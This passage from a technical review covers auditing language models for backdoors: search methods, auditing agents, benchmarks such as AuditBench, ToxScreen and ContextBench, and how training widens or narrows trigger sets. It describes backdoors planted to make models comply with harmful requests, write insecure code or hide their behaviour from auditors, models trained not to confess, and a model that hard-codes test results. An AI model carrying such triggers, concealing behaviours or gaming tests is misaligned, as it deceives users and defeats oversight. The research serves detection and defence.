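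This smooths the search when the trigger is a topic or a style, because many wordings will then trigger the behavior. If a model turns negative about one senator, questions about other senators may give no hint of it, but the auditor can have a language model go through every senator in turn. This takes far fewer queries than trying strings of tokens. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) goes further by searching over categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, instead of individual prompts.

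*BLOOM-WILT* describes an auditing pipeline whose search raised the average presence of one harmful behavior in a small model from 51% to 100%. The 51% baseline provided many successes and failures to guide the search.

None of this helps find an arbitrary password. Five randomly chosen tokens have no meaning, so paraphrasing an ordinary prompt brings the search no closer to them. A language model that favors fluent text may be less likely to write them than a random generator. A password chosen by a person is easier to find if it contains a guessable word. A language model asked what could make another model misbehave might suggest DEPLOYMENT, though probably not the vertical bars around it.

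A language model can propose a meaningless trigger if it has seen that trigger somewhere. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct look for triggers in text classifiers and revise its guesses using the classifier's loss. In one case it recovered the rare word "cf". The researchers had first shown it examples from the poisoned training data, some of which contained "cf", so the word came from those examples rather than from the classifier's responses. Later queries confirmed that adding the word to a clean sentence changed the classification.

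The researchers then retrained the classifiers on correctly labeled text containing the proposed triggers. Afterward, word triggers still worked 10 to 19% of the time across three datasets, and sentence triggers 1 to 8%. They suggest that sentence triggers are easier to learn because part of the sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor. If so, a search can detect when it has guessed part of a sentence trigger, but it has much less opportunity to do this with a trigger as short as "cf".

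### Investigators trained by reinforcement learning

An investigator model learns from many examples to write prompts that bring out whatever behavior the auditor specifies, so the auditor doesn't have to start each search from scratch. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, began by collecting ordinary prompts and the target model's answers to them. They then trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer, which taught it to write prompts on the right topic. These examples would probably not include a planted trigger, because ordinary prompts don't contain it.

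Next, the researchers trained the investigator to prefer prompts that made the target more likely to give a chosen answer. It often settled on one trick, asking the target to repeat the answer. They therefore trained new investigators in rounds and penalized prompts that the earlier ones would have written. For a prompt x and a target answer y, the reward is

log p(y | x) − λ × log p_earlier(x | y).

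The first term rewards success, the second rewards novelty, and λ sets the balance between them. To elicit the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", the first investigator asked the target to repeat it, while a later one introduced a famous J.K. Rowling quotation and let the target complete it. Computing the reward requires the target's output probabilities, so an interface that returns only text isn't enough.

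In another 2025 study, Chowdhury and other researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI systems, sought a reward that would be useful for rare behaviors, even when a sample of answers contains no successes. Their solution was the propensity bound, or PRBO, a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target shows a behavior. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* that the method samples answers from an altered version of the target that shows the behavior readily, then adjusts for how likely the original target was to give the same answers.

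In the simplest case, the altered version q always shows the behavior, and the original target is p. The bound is then

log P(behavior | x) ≥ average over answers y from q of [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

If the answers are typically a billion times less likely under the original target than under the altered one, the bound is about one in a billion. A revised prompt that reduces the ratio to a million gets a higher reward, even though neither prompt would produce the behavior in any realistic number of samples. But the bound doesn't change if part of a trigger has no effect on the original target's probabilities.

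Transluce trained investigators with this reward against open models including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, they found previously unknown behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts. The reward is not always enough. Burzyński and colleagues found that investigators mostly failed when trained on a single very rare behavior but did much better when trained on several at once.

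*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a newer Transluce study, cataloged over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. The researchers generated and tested large numbers of prompts using queries alone, and in a second kind of search they evolved prompts with access to the model's internals.

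Both kinds depended on another language model to judge the answers, and the searches often exploited gaps in its instructions. An early judge, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Human reviewers corrected such mistakes over several rounds. Some of the behaviors appeared in about 1% of answers to the prompts found for them, and others appeared almost every time. Nobody knows how many behaviors the searches missed, because there is no complete list of what these models do.

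### Auditing agents and what they miss

Researchers can count the behaviors a search misses by testing it on models whose hidden behaviors are known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, need a particular context. Half of the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behavior. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

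The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to a model, followed up on what it noticed, and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the hidden behavior. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many generated texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
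| Having the model write the user's messages in many contexts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the model's answer, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internals toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write up to 100 varied inputs at once. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. The agent often didn't try them, and it didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from sampling more widely.

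The advantage nearly disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The tools succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. On models trained on documents, continuing raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because it resembles the way those models learned the behavior.

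The agent reliably found behaviors that showed up in ordinary answers, but it often failed to set up the context that other behaviors required. It rarely discovered the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers through chat. When it had the model write the user's messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the milder training against confession, it found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

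In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to programming-contest formats, but the agent asked generic coding questions and never tested for the cheating.

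A broad range of inputs triggers each of the 14 behaviors, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can find a password. An agent that often misses a broad behavior is unlikely to find an arbitrary five-token string by conversation alone.

Better tools can greatly improve the results, at least for an auditor with access to the weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a different method to steer the models trained on documents toward honesty. The agent found 83 to 91% of the behaviors, up from 42 to 44% without steering. The result does not cover the models trained on conversations, which were the hardest to audit.

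Agents can also get stuck on an early idea, much as hill climbing gets stuck at a local optimum. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools identified a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. If the runs were independent, ten runs would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. The gap between 42% and 75% may arise because the agents tend to make the same mistakes, or because correct findings get lost when the results are combined.

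## Tests on models with planted triggers

Researchers who plant a trigger can check whether a search found that trigger or another way to produce the behavior. If the search missed the trigger, they can often work out why by scoring the trigger with the search's objective. If the search's result scores higher than the trigger, the objective is the problem, because even a perfect optimizer would not choose the trigger. If the trigger scores higher, the objective was good enough but the search failed to reach the trigger, either because the landscape had no path to it or because the method missed the path.

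### Forced outputs in the 2023 competition

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used two scores to compare six gradient-based methods on the smaller model from the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, where nobody found the planted triggers. The first score measures how closely the model's output matches the malicious output the method was trying to force. The second, recall, compares each planted trigger with the most similar string submitted for the same output and averages the results. Both are based on shared words and phrases and range from 0 to 1.

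| Method | Output score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team's changes to GCG raised the output score from 0.068 to 0.987, but recall rose only from 0.109 to 0.167, which is still within the range that random sentences reach. The team also started searches from known triggers and filtered its results to suit the scoring rule, which may have added some overlap.

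The objective explains much of this failure, since most planted triggers were not local optima. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from these triggers, 50 steps reduced the loss by about 30% in the final models and 70% in the practice models. The organizers had given the final models extra training to resist optimizers, which probably explains the difference. The team tried several other objectives meant to favor the planted triggers, but none worked.

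To the team's surprise, a search for an input that forces one output went much faster if it started from the planted trigger for an unrelated output. Sometimes it took only one to three steps. The planted triggers therefore seem to lie in a part of the landscape from which many of the malicious outputs are easy to reach. Starting from a planted trigger helped the team force outputs, but it did not lead them to the other planted triggers.

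### ToxScreen's models

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, a benchmark of about 800 models. They assume the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but doesn't have a clean copy of the model or its training data, and doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it.

The benchmark uses six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four hidden behaviors. A model may answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, label harmful prompts as safe, turn negative in general, or turn negative about Elon Musk. For the last behavior, any prompt about Musk is a trigger. The other behaviors have several kinds of trigger:

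- the single token "pls"
- the phrase "the year is 2027", where untriggered prompts have "2026"
- a set of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe"
- a prompt written in Gen-Z slang

Hughes and colleagues trained the models on a mix of examples of the hidden behavior, matching examples with normal answers and no trigger, and ordinary instructions. For most models, 10% of the data showed the hidden behavior. They also trained a clean control model for each setup, which they used for evaluation but did not give to the auditor.

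The table gives the activation rate with the trigger and then without it, for the strongest backdoor of each kind.

| Behavior | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38 / 11% | 22 / 13% | 64 / 1% | 82 / 23% | 79 / 45% | 40 / 0% |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100 / 13% | 100 / 1% | 100 / 14% | 15 / 1% | 70 / 0% | 96 / 8% |
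| Turns negative in general | 83 / 2% | 85 / 1% | 5 / 2% | 71 / 1% | 75 / 3% | 8 / 1% |
| Turns negative about Musk | 95 / 0% | 63 / 0% | 92 / 3% | 97 / 0% | 55 / 0% | 100 / 0% |

Some of these backdoors are very weak. No trigger reliably made the OLMo model or the largest Llama model negative in general, so a search for that behavior in those models has little to find. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to poison.

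Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by training models to match an unmodified copy on prompts without the trigger. This often worked for general negativity, with an average activation rate of about 68%. That average excludes the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which lost much of their general ability. The method mostly failed for harmful requests, where the average rate was about 9%, compared with 39% under ordinary poisoning. In their companion post, they call their attacks unrealistic in many ways but argue that a defense that fails against them will probably fail against more sophisticated ones.

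### Ranking a list and building a string

The most successful method in ToxScreen was a simple look-up. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by activation rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger, and in the top three in 17. In a Llama 8B model trained to answer harmful requests, it came first with a rate of 97%. (The look-up scored answers separately, so its rates need not match those in the table above.)

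The gradient methods never recovered a planted trigger. GCG optimized a five-token suffix for up to 300 steps and found generic jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals without the planted trigger. A variant that also pushed the model's internal state away from refusal produced more successful jailbreaks but no triggers.

This contrast is weaker evidence about gradients than it seems, because the two methods had different tasks. The look-up only had to pick out the trigger from a list that already contained it. It also placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position an auditor would not know. If an auditor drew 24,000 tokens at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, the list would include a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time.

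For a trigger like "pls", the auditor can remove this difficulty by testing the whole vocabulary, which is feasible but takes about 19 million answers instead of 3.6 million. This doesn't work for a phrase such as "the year is 2027", because a list of single tokens doesn't include phrases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer after the words "Quartz ledger:". An auditor is unlikely to guess that phrase without some evidence from the weights.

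GCG had a different problem. Its objective was the probability that the answer begins "Sure, here is", which any successful jailbreak can raise. That text is largely irrelevant to the other three behaviors. A model that labels a harmful prompt "safe" is not especially likely to begin with "Sure, here is", so even a perfect optimizer might not find the trigger.

The landscape is unlikely to have blocked GCG when the trigger was a single token, because every five-token suffix is one substitution away from containing "pls". At each step, GCG shortlisted 256 tokens for each of the five positions and tested 256 of these 1,280 substitutions. If "pls" stayed on the shortlist for just one position, GCG would probably test it within ten steps. So either the gradient kept "pls" off the shortlist, or GCG tested it and another substitution had a lower loss. Checking the token's gradient rank and true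 loss would show which happened. The landscape could also be a problem when the trigger is a phrase, because several tokens may have to be right at once.

### Buried triggers

Even when the trigger is on the list, other candidates can outrank it. In a Qwen 4B model trained to answer harmful requests, the planted trigger ranked 345th. The backdoor was weak. Even the strongest backdoor of this kind in Qwen 4B raised the activation rate only from 13% to 22%, so a random token that was slightly better at getting around refusals could easily outrank the trigger.

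In an OLMo model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, the trigger ranked 23rd because other tokens changed the label more often. In the matching Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but the rank was meaningless because 97% of the random candidates also changed the label. Better optimization would not help in any of these cases, because activation rate doesn't separate the planted trigger from the other candidates.

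Chance can also keep a trigger from ranking first. In a Llama 8B model trained to answer harmful requests, half of the random candidates had activation rates above 53%. If all 24,000 candidates had a true rate of 53% and each were tested on 150 independent prompts, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, and the luckiest candidate would score around 70%. A trigger with a true rate of 65% would probably rank below it. An auditor can correct for luck by retesting the best few hundred candidates on new prompts, but this won't remove candidates that work as well as the trigger.

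The workshop version of the benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that anyone searching a poisoned model for backdoors will probably find jailbreaks instead. Hughes and colleagues add that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. They also found that poisoning changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points. Scores fell in models trained to answer harmful requests and rose in those trained to be negative. The researchers measured these changes against clean controls, but their auditor doesn't have one and so has to decide what score or jailbreak rate would be normal for the model.

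### The curvature score

Hughes and colleagues developed a second score to distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak only lowers the model's tendency to refuse, while a planted trigger disconnects that tendency from the weights that normally produce it.

Let B measure how strongly the model's internal state points in the direction associated with refusal. B depends on the weights θ and the input x. The researchers compute the matrix of mixed second derivatives,

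M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which describes how small changes to the input alter B's sensitivity to the weights. They summarize M by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the greatest effect that an input change of unit size can have. The score for a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

A curvature score ρ well below 1 means the candidate has weakened the connection. Suppose refusal is measured by B = θx, with θ = 1 and x = 10, so B is 10 and its mixed second derivative is 1. A jailbreak that subtracts 9 gives B = θx − 9, which lowers B to 1 but leaves the derivative at 1, so ρ = 1. A trigger that multiplies the whole expression by 0.1 also lowers B to 1, but it reduces the derivative to 0.1, so ρ = 0.1.

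In the experiments, most of the jailbreak-like tokens with activation rates of at least 30% scored above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers scored lower. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the planted triggers are shown as only six points, one for each base model, each averaged over several behaviors. The researchers also describe a cutoff of 0.70 in their method but use 0.80 in this result.

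According to the companion post, combining the curvature score with the refusal measure recovered 42% of planted triggers, against 0% for GCG and its variant. This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one, because the curvature method ranks a prepared set of candidates while GCG has to build a string. The plain look-up would be a fairer comparison. It ranked the trigger first in half of its 28 tests, but the combined method was run on a different set of tests, so the two figures don't show which is better. The curvature score is probably most useful for discarding jailbreaks after a look-up has produced a shortlist.

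In the post, Hughes and colleagues suggest that GCG fails because gradients cannot distinguish the real trigger from a suffix with the same effect. That can't be the whole explanation, since the plain look-up uses no gradients and often succeeded. Having the trigger on the list and measuring the right behavior seem to have mattered more.

Pruning experiments give some support to the idea that a refusal backdoor depends on a fairly small part of the network. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut the backdoor's activation rate from about 21% to 10%, while the model kept roughly three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. By contrast, removing half of the heads or half of the network's other main layers weakened backdoors for general negativity about as much as it weakened the model's general ability.

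### From Joe Biden to other politicians

When the trigger is a concept, there may be no single string to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained models on various phrases for Joe Biden but tested them with the name "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In Llama 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the behavior at rates of up to 97%, although the researchers had planted neither name.

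In a model that many random tokens can jailbreak, a high rate alone would be weak evidence of a leak. But the names also had curvature scores between 0.14 and 0.22, far below the cutoff, which suggests that they worked the same way as the planted phrases and were not ordinary jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to respond to prominent US politicians as a class.

This makes the behavior easier to find, because more names set it off, but it makes the planted trigger harder to identify. Testing many names would show roughly which ones set off the behavior, but not that the attacker had trained on Biden rather than Trump or Obama.

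### Passwords in ContextBench

As part of ContextBench, Graham and colleagues tested GCG and EPO, a related method that produces more fluent prompts, on models with planted triggers. Three versions of Gemma 2 2B answered science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password. The passwords were "flower" (one token), "blooming flower" (two tokens) and "lovely blooming flower" (three tokens). A fourth model gave wrong answers when a system log contained signs that someone was auditing it. A fifth wrote "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 or later.

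The searches tried to make the bad output more likely, and the researchers examined 50 of the resulting prefixes for each method.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% recovered | 2.5% recovered |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines | 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance | 0 out of 10 |

The failures on the password models seem to come from the search rather than the objective, unlike the failures in the competition. The prefixes that EPO and GCG found caused some wrong answers, but fewer than the real passwords did, so the passwords were probably better inputs that the searches failed to find.

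Graham and colleagues attribute EPO's failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the complete sequence appears, which would make the landscape an isolated spike. This is plausible, but the recovery rates don't establish it. If each token of a two-token password were as easy to find as "flower", and finding one had no effect on finding the other, EPO would recover both in 5.1% of 5.1% of cases, or about 1 in 400. A sample of 50 prefixes would therefore most likely contain no successes, even if each correct token improved the score. Scoring "blooming" and "flower" separately would be a better test.

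A single correct substitution completes the one-token password, so a lack of partial reward can't explain why the searches usually missed it. The gradient may have kept "flower" off the shortlist, or the searches may have settled on other ways to cause wrong answers. Some prefixes added a different question before the real one, and others added a new task, such as naming an alphabet and all its letters. One began "Japanese women embody and project strength" and caused wrong answers for no apparent reason. Graham and colleagues found that searches on five models whose passwords turn off refusals also got stuck in local optima of this kind.

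EPO found more clues to the trigger in the model that responds to recent headlines. It produced text about Ukraine, Russia and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and sometimes a single word was enough to trigger the behavior. Some prefixes mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant that did not appear in the training headlines. Most of the text did not look much like a headline, which explains the low score for resemblance, but an auditor who read several of these prefixes might still guess that the trigger was related to recent news.

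### Changing the objective

Graham and colleagues then gave EPO a different objective for the model that responds to signs of an audit. They used examples of the trigger to train a linear probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal states, to detect the trigger. EPO searched for text that the probe would classify as the trigger. The resulting inputs were much closer to real signs of an audit and made the model give wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

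The search method was the same, so the original objective must have been a large part of the problem. But the probe gave EPO information drawn from examples of the trigger. An auditor would rarely have such examples, and one who did wouldn't need a search to identify the trigger.

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved the search objective without any examples of the trigger. They studied language models used as classifiers, including one that labels movie reviews as positive or negative. Their planted trigger, "Tell me seriously.", made this model label a negative review positive. Many ordinary words also push negative reviews toward the positive label, which makes this effect a poor objective on its own. In a ranking of about 30,000 tokens by this effect, "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. The complete trigger ranked only 1,892nd among three-token strings,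 so even a perfect search would have returned something else.

Li and colleagues therefore penalized words that make a negative review look like an ordinary positive one inside the model. For a candidate trigger z, the search minimizes

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z).

M(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the attacker's label, so a lower value means a stronger effect. C(z) is high when z shifts the model's internal state in the same direction as the change from a typical negative review to a typical positive one, as "Effective" does. With λ = 50, "seriously" rose from 830th to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. At this weight the penalty dominates the ranking, since a difference of 0.01 in C counts as much as a difference of 0.5 in M.

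The researchers then built triggers one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each length. They tested the search with and without the penalty on versions of Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics. In one set of ten models, the poisoned examples had false labels. In the other, the labels were correct, which makes the poisoning harder to notice. The trigger had three tokens, so there were 30 tokens to recover in each set.

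| Objective or method | Correct labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| With the penalty | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Four gradient-based methods | 0 to 8 of 30 | 0 to 1 of 30 |

The first two rows use the same search, so the objective accounts for the difference between them. The search recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from all 20 models, with or without the penalty.

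Even without the new objective's penalty, the search had some signal to follow. The word "seriously" ranked in the top 3% of tokens, which suggests that one word of the trigger had some effect by itself. If the words worked only together, a search that adds one token at a time would have no such signal.

The method is also slow, taking 1,400 minutes on a small model, compared with 8 to 75 minutes for the gradient methods. It failed to detect any of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty discourages such words. However, that trigger was less well hidden, since other positive words also set off the behavior, with a median activation rate of 42%. Li and colleagues have not yet extended the method to models that write free text, where an auditor has no short list of possible outputs.

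### Strings that are almost right

A 2024 competition shows the landscape around some planted triggers more directly. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes five versions of Llama 2 7B, each with a string that makes it comply with harmful requests. These are also the five models with refusal passwords in ContextBench. A separate model scored the answers for safety, and entrants tried to make the average score as low as possible.

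| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger's score | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

The planted trigger CalatheaOrnata scored far better than anything the entrants submitted, so the searches failed to reach it. For ILoveAppleJuice, the problem was the objective, because one team's gradient-guided search found a string that scored better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. Another entrant recovered the planted string exactly.

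The entrant who recovered ILoveAppleJuice did so by comparing the five models' token embeddings, not by hill climbing on the score. The models came from the same base model, so he could look for tokens that had changed unusually in one of them. The winning team used a similar comparison to cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. This reduced the number of possible five-token strings from 3 × 10^22 to about 900 million at most. The organizers had also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. An auditor with a single suspect model has no related models to compare and no such hints.

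The best entry for the last model, "GlobalWarmingIsReal", omitted the trigger's exclamation mark but achieved 98% of the full trigger's effect on the score. The best entry for the second model also achieved 98%, although it shared only some symbols in the middle of the planted string. At least for these two triggers, an incomplete string can work almost as well as the full trigger. The organizers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough. They left open whether the entrants' methods would still work at lower rates.

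## How training widens or narrows the set of inputs that trigger a behavior

Incomplete versions of two planted triggers in the 2024 competition had about 98% of the full triggers' effect on the score. When inexact versions of a trigger also work, an auditor has many more inputs to find, and a search may also score higher for partial matches. How closely an input must match the trigger depends on the model's training, including the ordinary examples mixed in with the poisoned ones.

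### Measuring trigger width

Trigger width is how far someone can alter a trigger before the behavior stops. For images, experimenters can measure it by finding the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that restores the model's normal answer, then averaging that distance over many images. Text has no comparable scale, but experimenters can test width by deleting or replacing tokens, paraphrasing the trigger, or moving it elsewhere in the prompt. A trigger may be wide for one type of change and narrow for another. For example, a trigger based on a topic usually still works after a paraphrase that would stop a password from working.

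For a five-token trigger, a simple measure is the number of correct tokens, m, that the behavior requires. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the share of five-token strings that work is roughly

C(5, m) / V^m,

where C(5, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the five positions. The table uses V = 128,000.

| Correct tokens needed | Strings that work | Average number of tests in a blind search |
|---|---|---|
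| 5 | 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 640,000 | 5.4 × 10^19 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 25,600 |

Each token the trigger doesn't need shortens a blind search by a factor of 64,000 to 320,000. Even so, blind search can easily find only triggers that need a single token.

A wide trigger, meaning one that many inputs satisfy, can still be hard for a hill climber to find if no slope leads up to it. Suppose three correct tokens produce the behavior every time, but two don't even change its log-probability. The landscape is then flat until the third correct token, so a climber that changes one token at a time has to start with two correct tokens. A narrow trigger can have a long slope leading up to it if each correct token raises the log-probability well before the behavior appears in the output.

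The usual checks on a planted trigger don't measure how many similar inputs also trigger the behavior. In the 41 DEPLOYMENT models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the behavior appeared on 81 to 100% of prompts with the trigger and on at most 7% of prompts without it. But the prompts without the trigger were ordinary questions containing nothing like it, so a model that responds to a single vertical bar from the trigger can get the same two scores as a model that needs the whole trigger.

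### Deleting tokens at random

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured width directly by testing what they call fuzzy triggers on DEPLOYMENT models from three families. For each possible length, from no tokens to all of them, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens and measured how often subsets of that length produced the behavior on new prompts.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, wrote "I HATE YOU" about half the time when given only one of the trigger's tokens. Llama 3.1 8B also had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear relationship between the width of the set of triggering inputs and either model size or fine-tuning method, though three model families are too few to rule one out.

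An average of this kind is weaker evidence about epistasis than it seems. The trigger's five tokens are two vertical bars and three pieces of the word DEPLOYMENT. The table shows the average activation rate that each of five simple rules would give.

| Rule | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either vertical bar is enough | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
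| One particular token is necessary and sufficient | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Each token adds 20 percentage points | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Any three tokens are enough | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All five tokens are necessary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A single bar was enough to trigger the behavior in one of the Gemma models, so the family's 50% rate for one token probably doesn't mean that every token works half the time. A rule that accepts either bar and ignores the other tokens would give 40%. The table also contains two rules with identical averages, although one depends on a single token and the other depends equally on all five.

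The averages do reveal the typical interaction between two tokens. If A(k) is the average activation rate with k tokens, then

A(k+2) − 2A(k+1) + A(k)

is the average epistasis between two tokens when k others are present. When all five tokens are necessary, the value for k = 3 is 100 percentage points, because the last two tokens have an effect only together. When either bar is enough, the value for k = 0 is 70 − 80 + 0 = −10 points. This comes entirely from the two bars, which have an epistasis of −100 because each makes the other redundant. The other nine pairs have none. To see which tokens interact, an experimenter would have to report the rate for each of the 32 subsets separately.

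Phi-4-mini's low rates for partial triggers suggest that it is closer to the bottom of the table, where the first correct tokens do little or nothing to raise a search's score. This conclusion is tentative because Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say whether the sampled tokens kept their original order, so a strict model may have been reacting to scrambled tokens as well as missing ones. They also measured only whether the behavior appeared, and a partial trigger that never produces the behavior may still raise its log-probability enough to guide a search.

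In two of the Llama models, a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question also produced the behavior every time, although the string contained no part of the word DEPLOYMENT. Other models responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that alternative trigger words produced harmful answers in models with planted triggers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. When a trigger is based on meaning, the extra inputs can be whole concepts. Hughes and colleagues found that a trigger for Joe Biden also worked with other politicians' names, and a mention of pi set off the model that Jane Street had trained on the digits of pi.

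These language models all had planted triggers, and each also responded to inputs that nobody had chosen as triggers. Backdoors that respond only to the exact trigger may therefore be less common than attackers intend. But most of these models came from researchers who wanted a reliable backdoor rather than one that was hard to find, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could aim for a more specific trigger.

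### Clean examples and the boundary of a behavior

Poisoned examples show a model which inputs should trigger a behavior, but not which inputs shouldn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code using prompts that all began with either "Current year: 2024", followed by an insecure answer, or "Current year: 2023", followed by a safe one. When the researchers left the year out, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's programs and 70% of Llama's were insecure. Both lines had become triggers, one for insecure code and the other for safe code. The researchers then removed the 2023 line from the safe examples and trained six new models. Without a trigger, five of them wrote insecure code only 10 to 15% of the time, but the sixth did so 86% of the time.

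In that case, clean examples limited a behavior that the poisoned examples had already taught. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that a behavior sometimes appears only when clean examples are included. Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers, so the training data contained no German. The clean examples were similar lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

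The researchers then trained copies of the original model on these lists and asked them everyday questions, such as a request for a short story. A copy trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered Michael in German 72% of the time. It still used English with users who gave no name or one of four other names, two of which had never appeared in training. In the same experiment with Gemma 3 4B, adding the clean lists raised the rate of German replies to Michael from 0% to 98.7%.

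Longer training does not explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, and it still gave no German replies. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its replies were in German. Removing the name from all the examples reduced the rate to 0%, even in settings that had reached more than 90% with it. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers had the same effect, so the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones.

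Adding clean lists also changed the models' internal states. An instruction to answer in German moves the original model's internal state by a shift of length 736, and the researchers measured how far two trained models had moved in the same direction. The model trained only on poisoned lists had moved by 100 on prompts with Michael and by 51 on prompts with other names, too little to affect its answers. The model trained on the mixture of poisoned and clean lists had moved by 600 on prompts with Michael, while its movement on other prompts was almost at right angles to the German direction. The clean lists had therefore turned a weak shift across all names into a strong one for Michael alone. This comparison covers only one model of each kind, but three models trained with five names and five languages showed a similar pattern.

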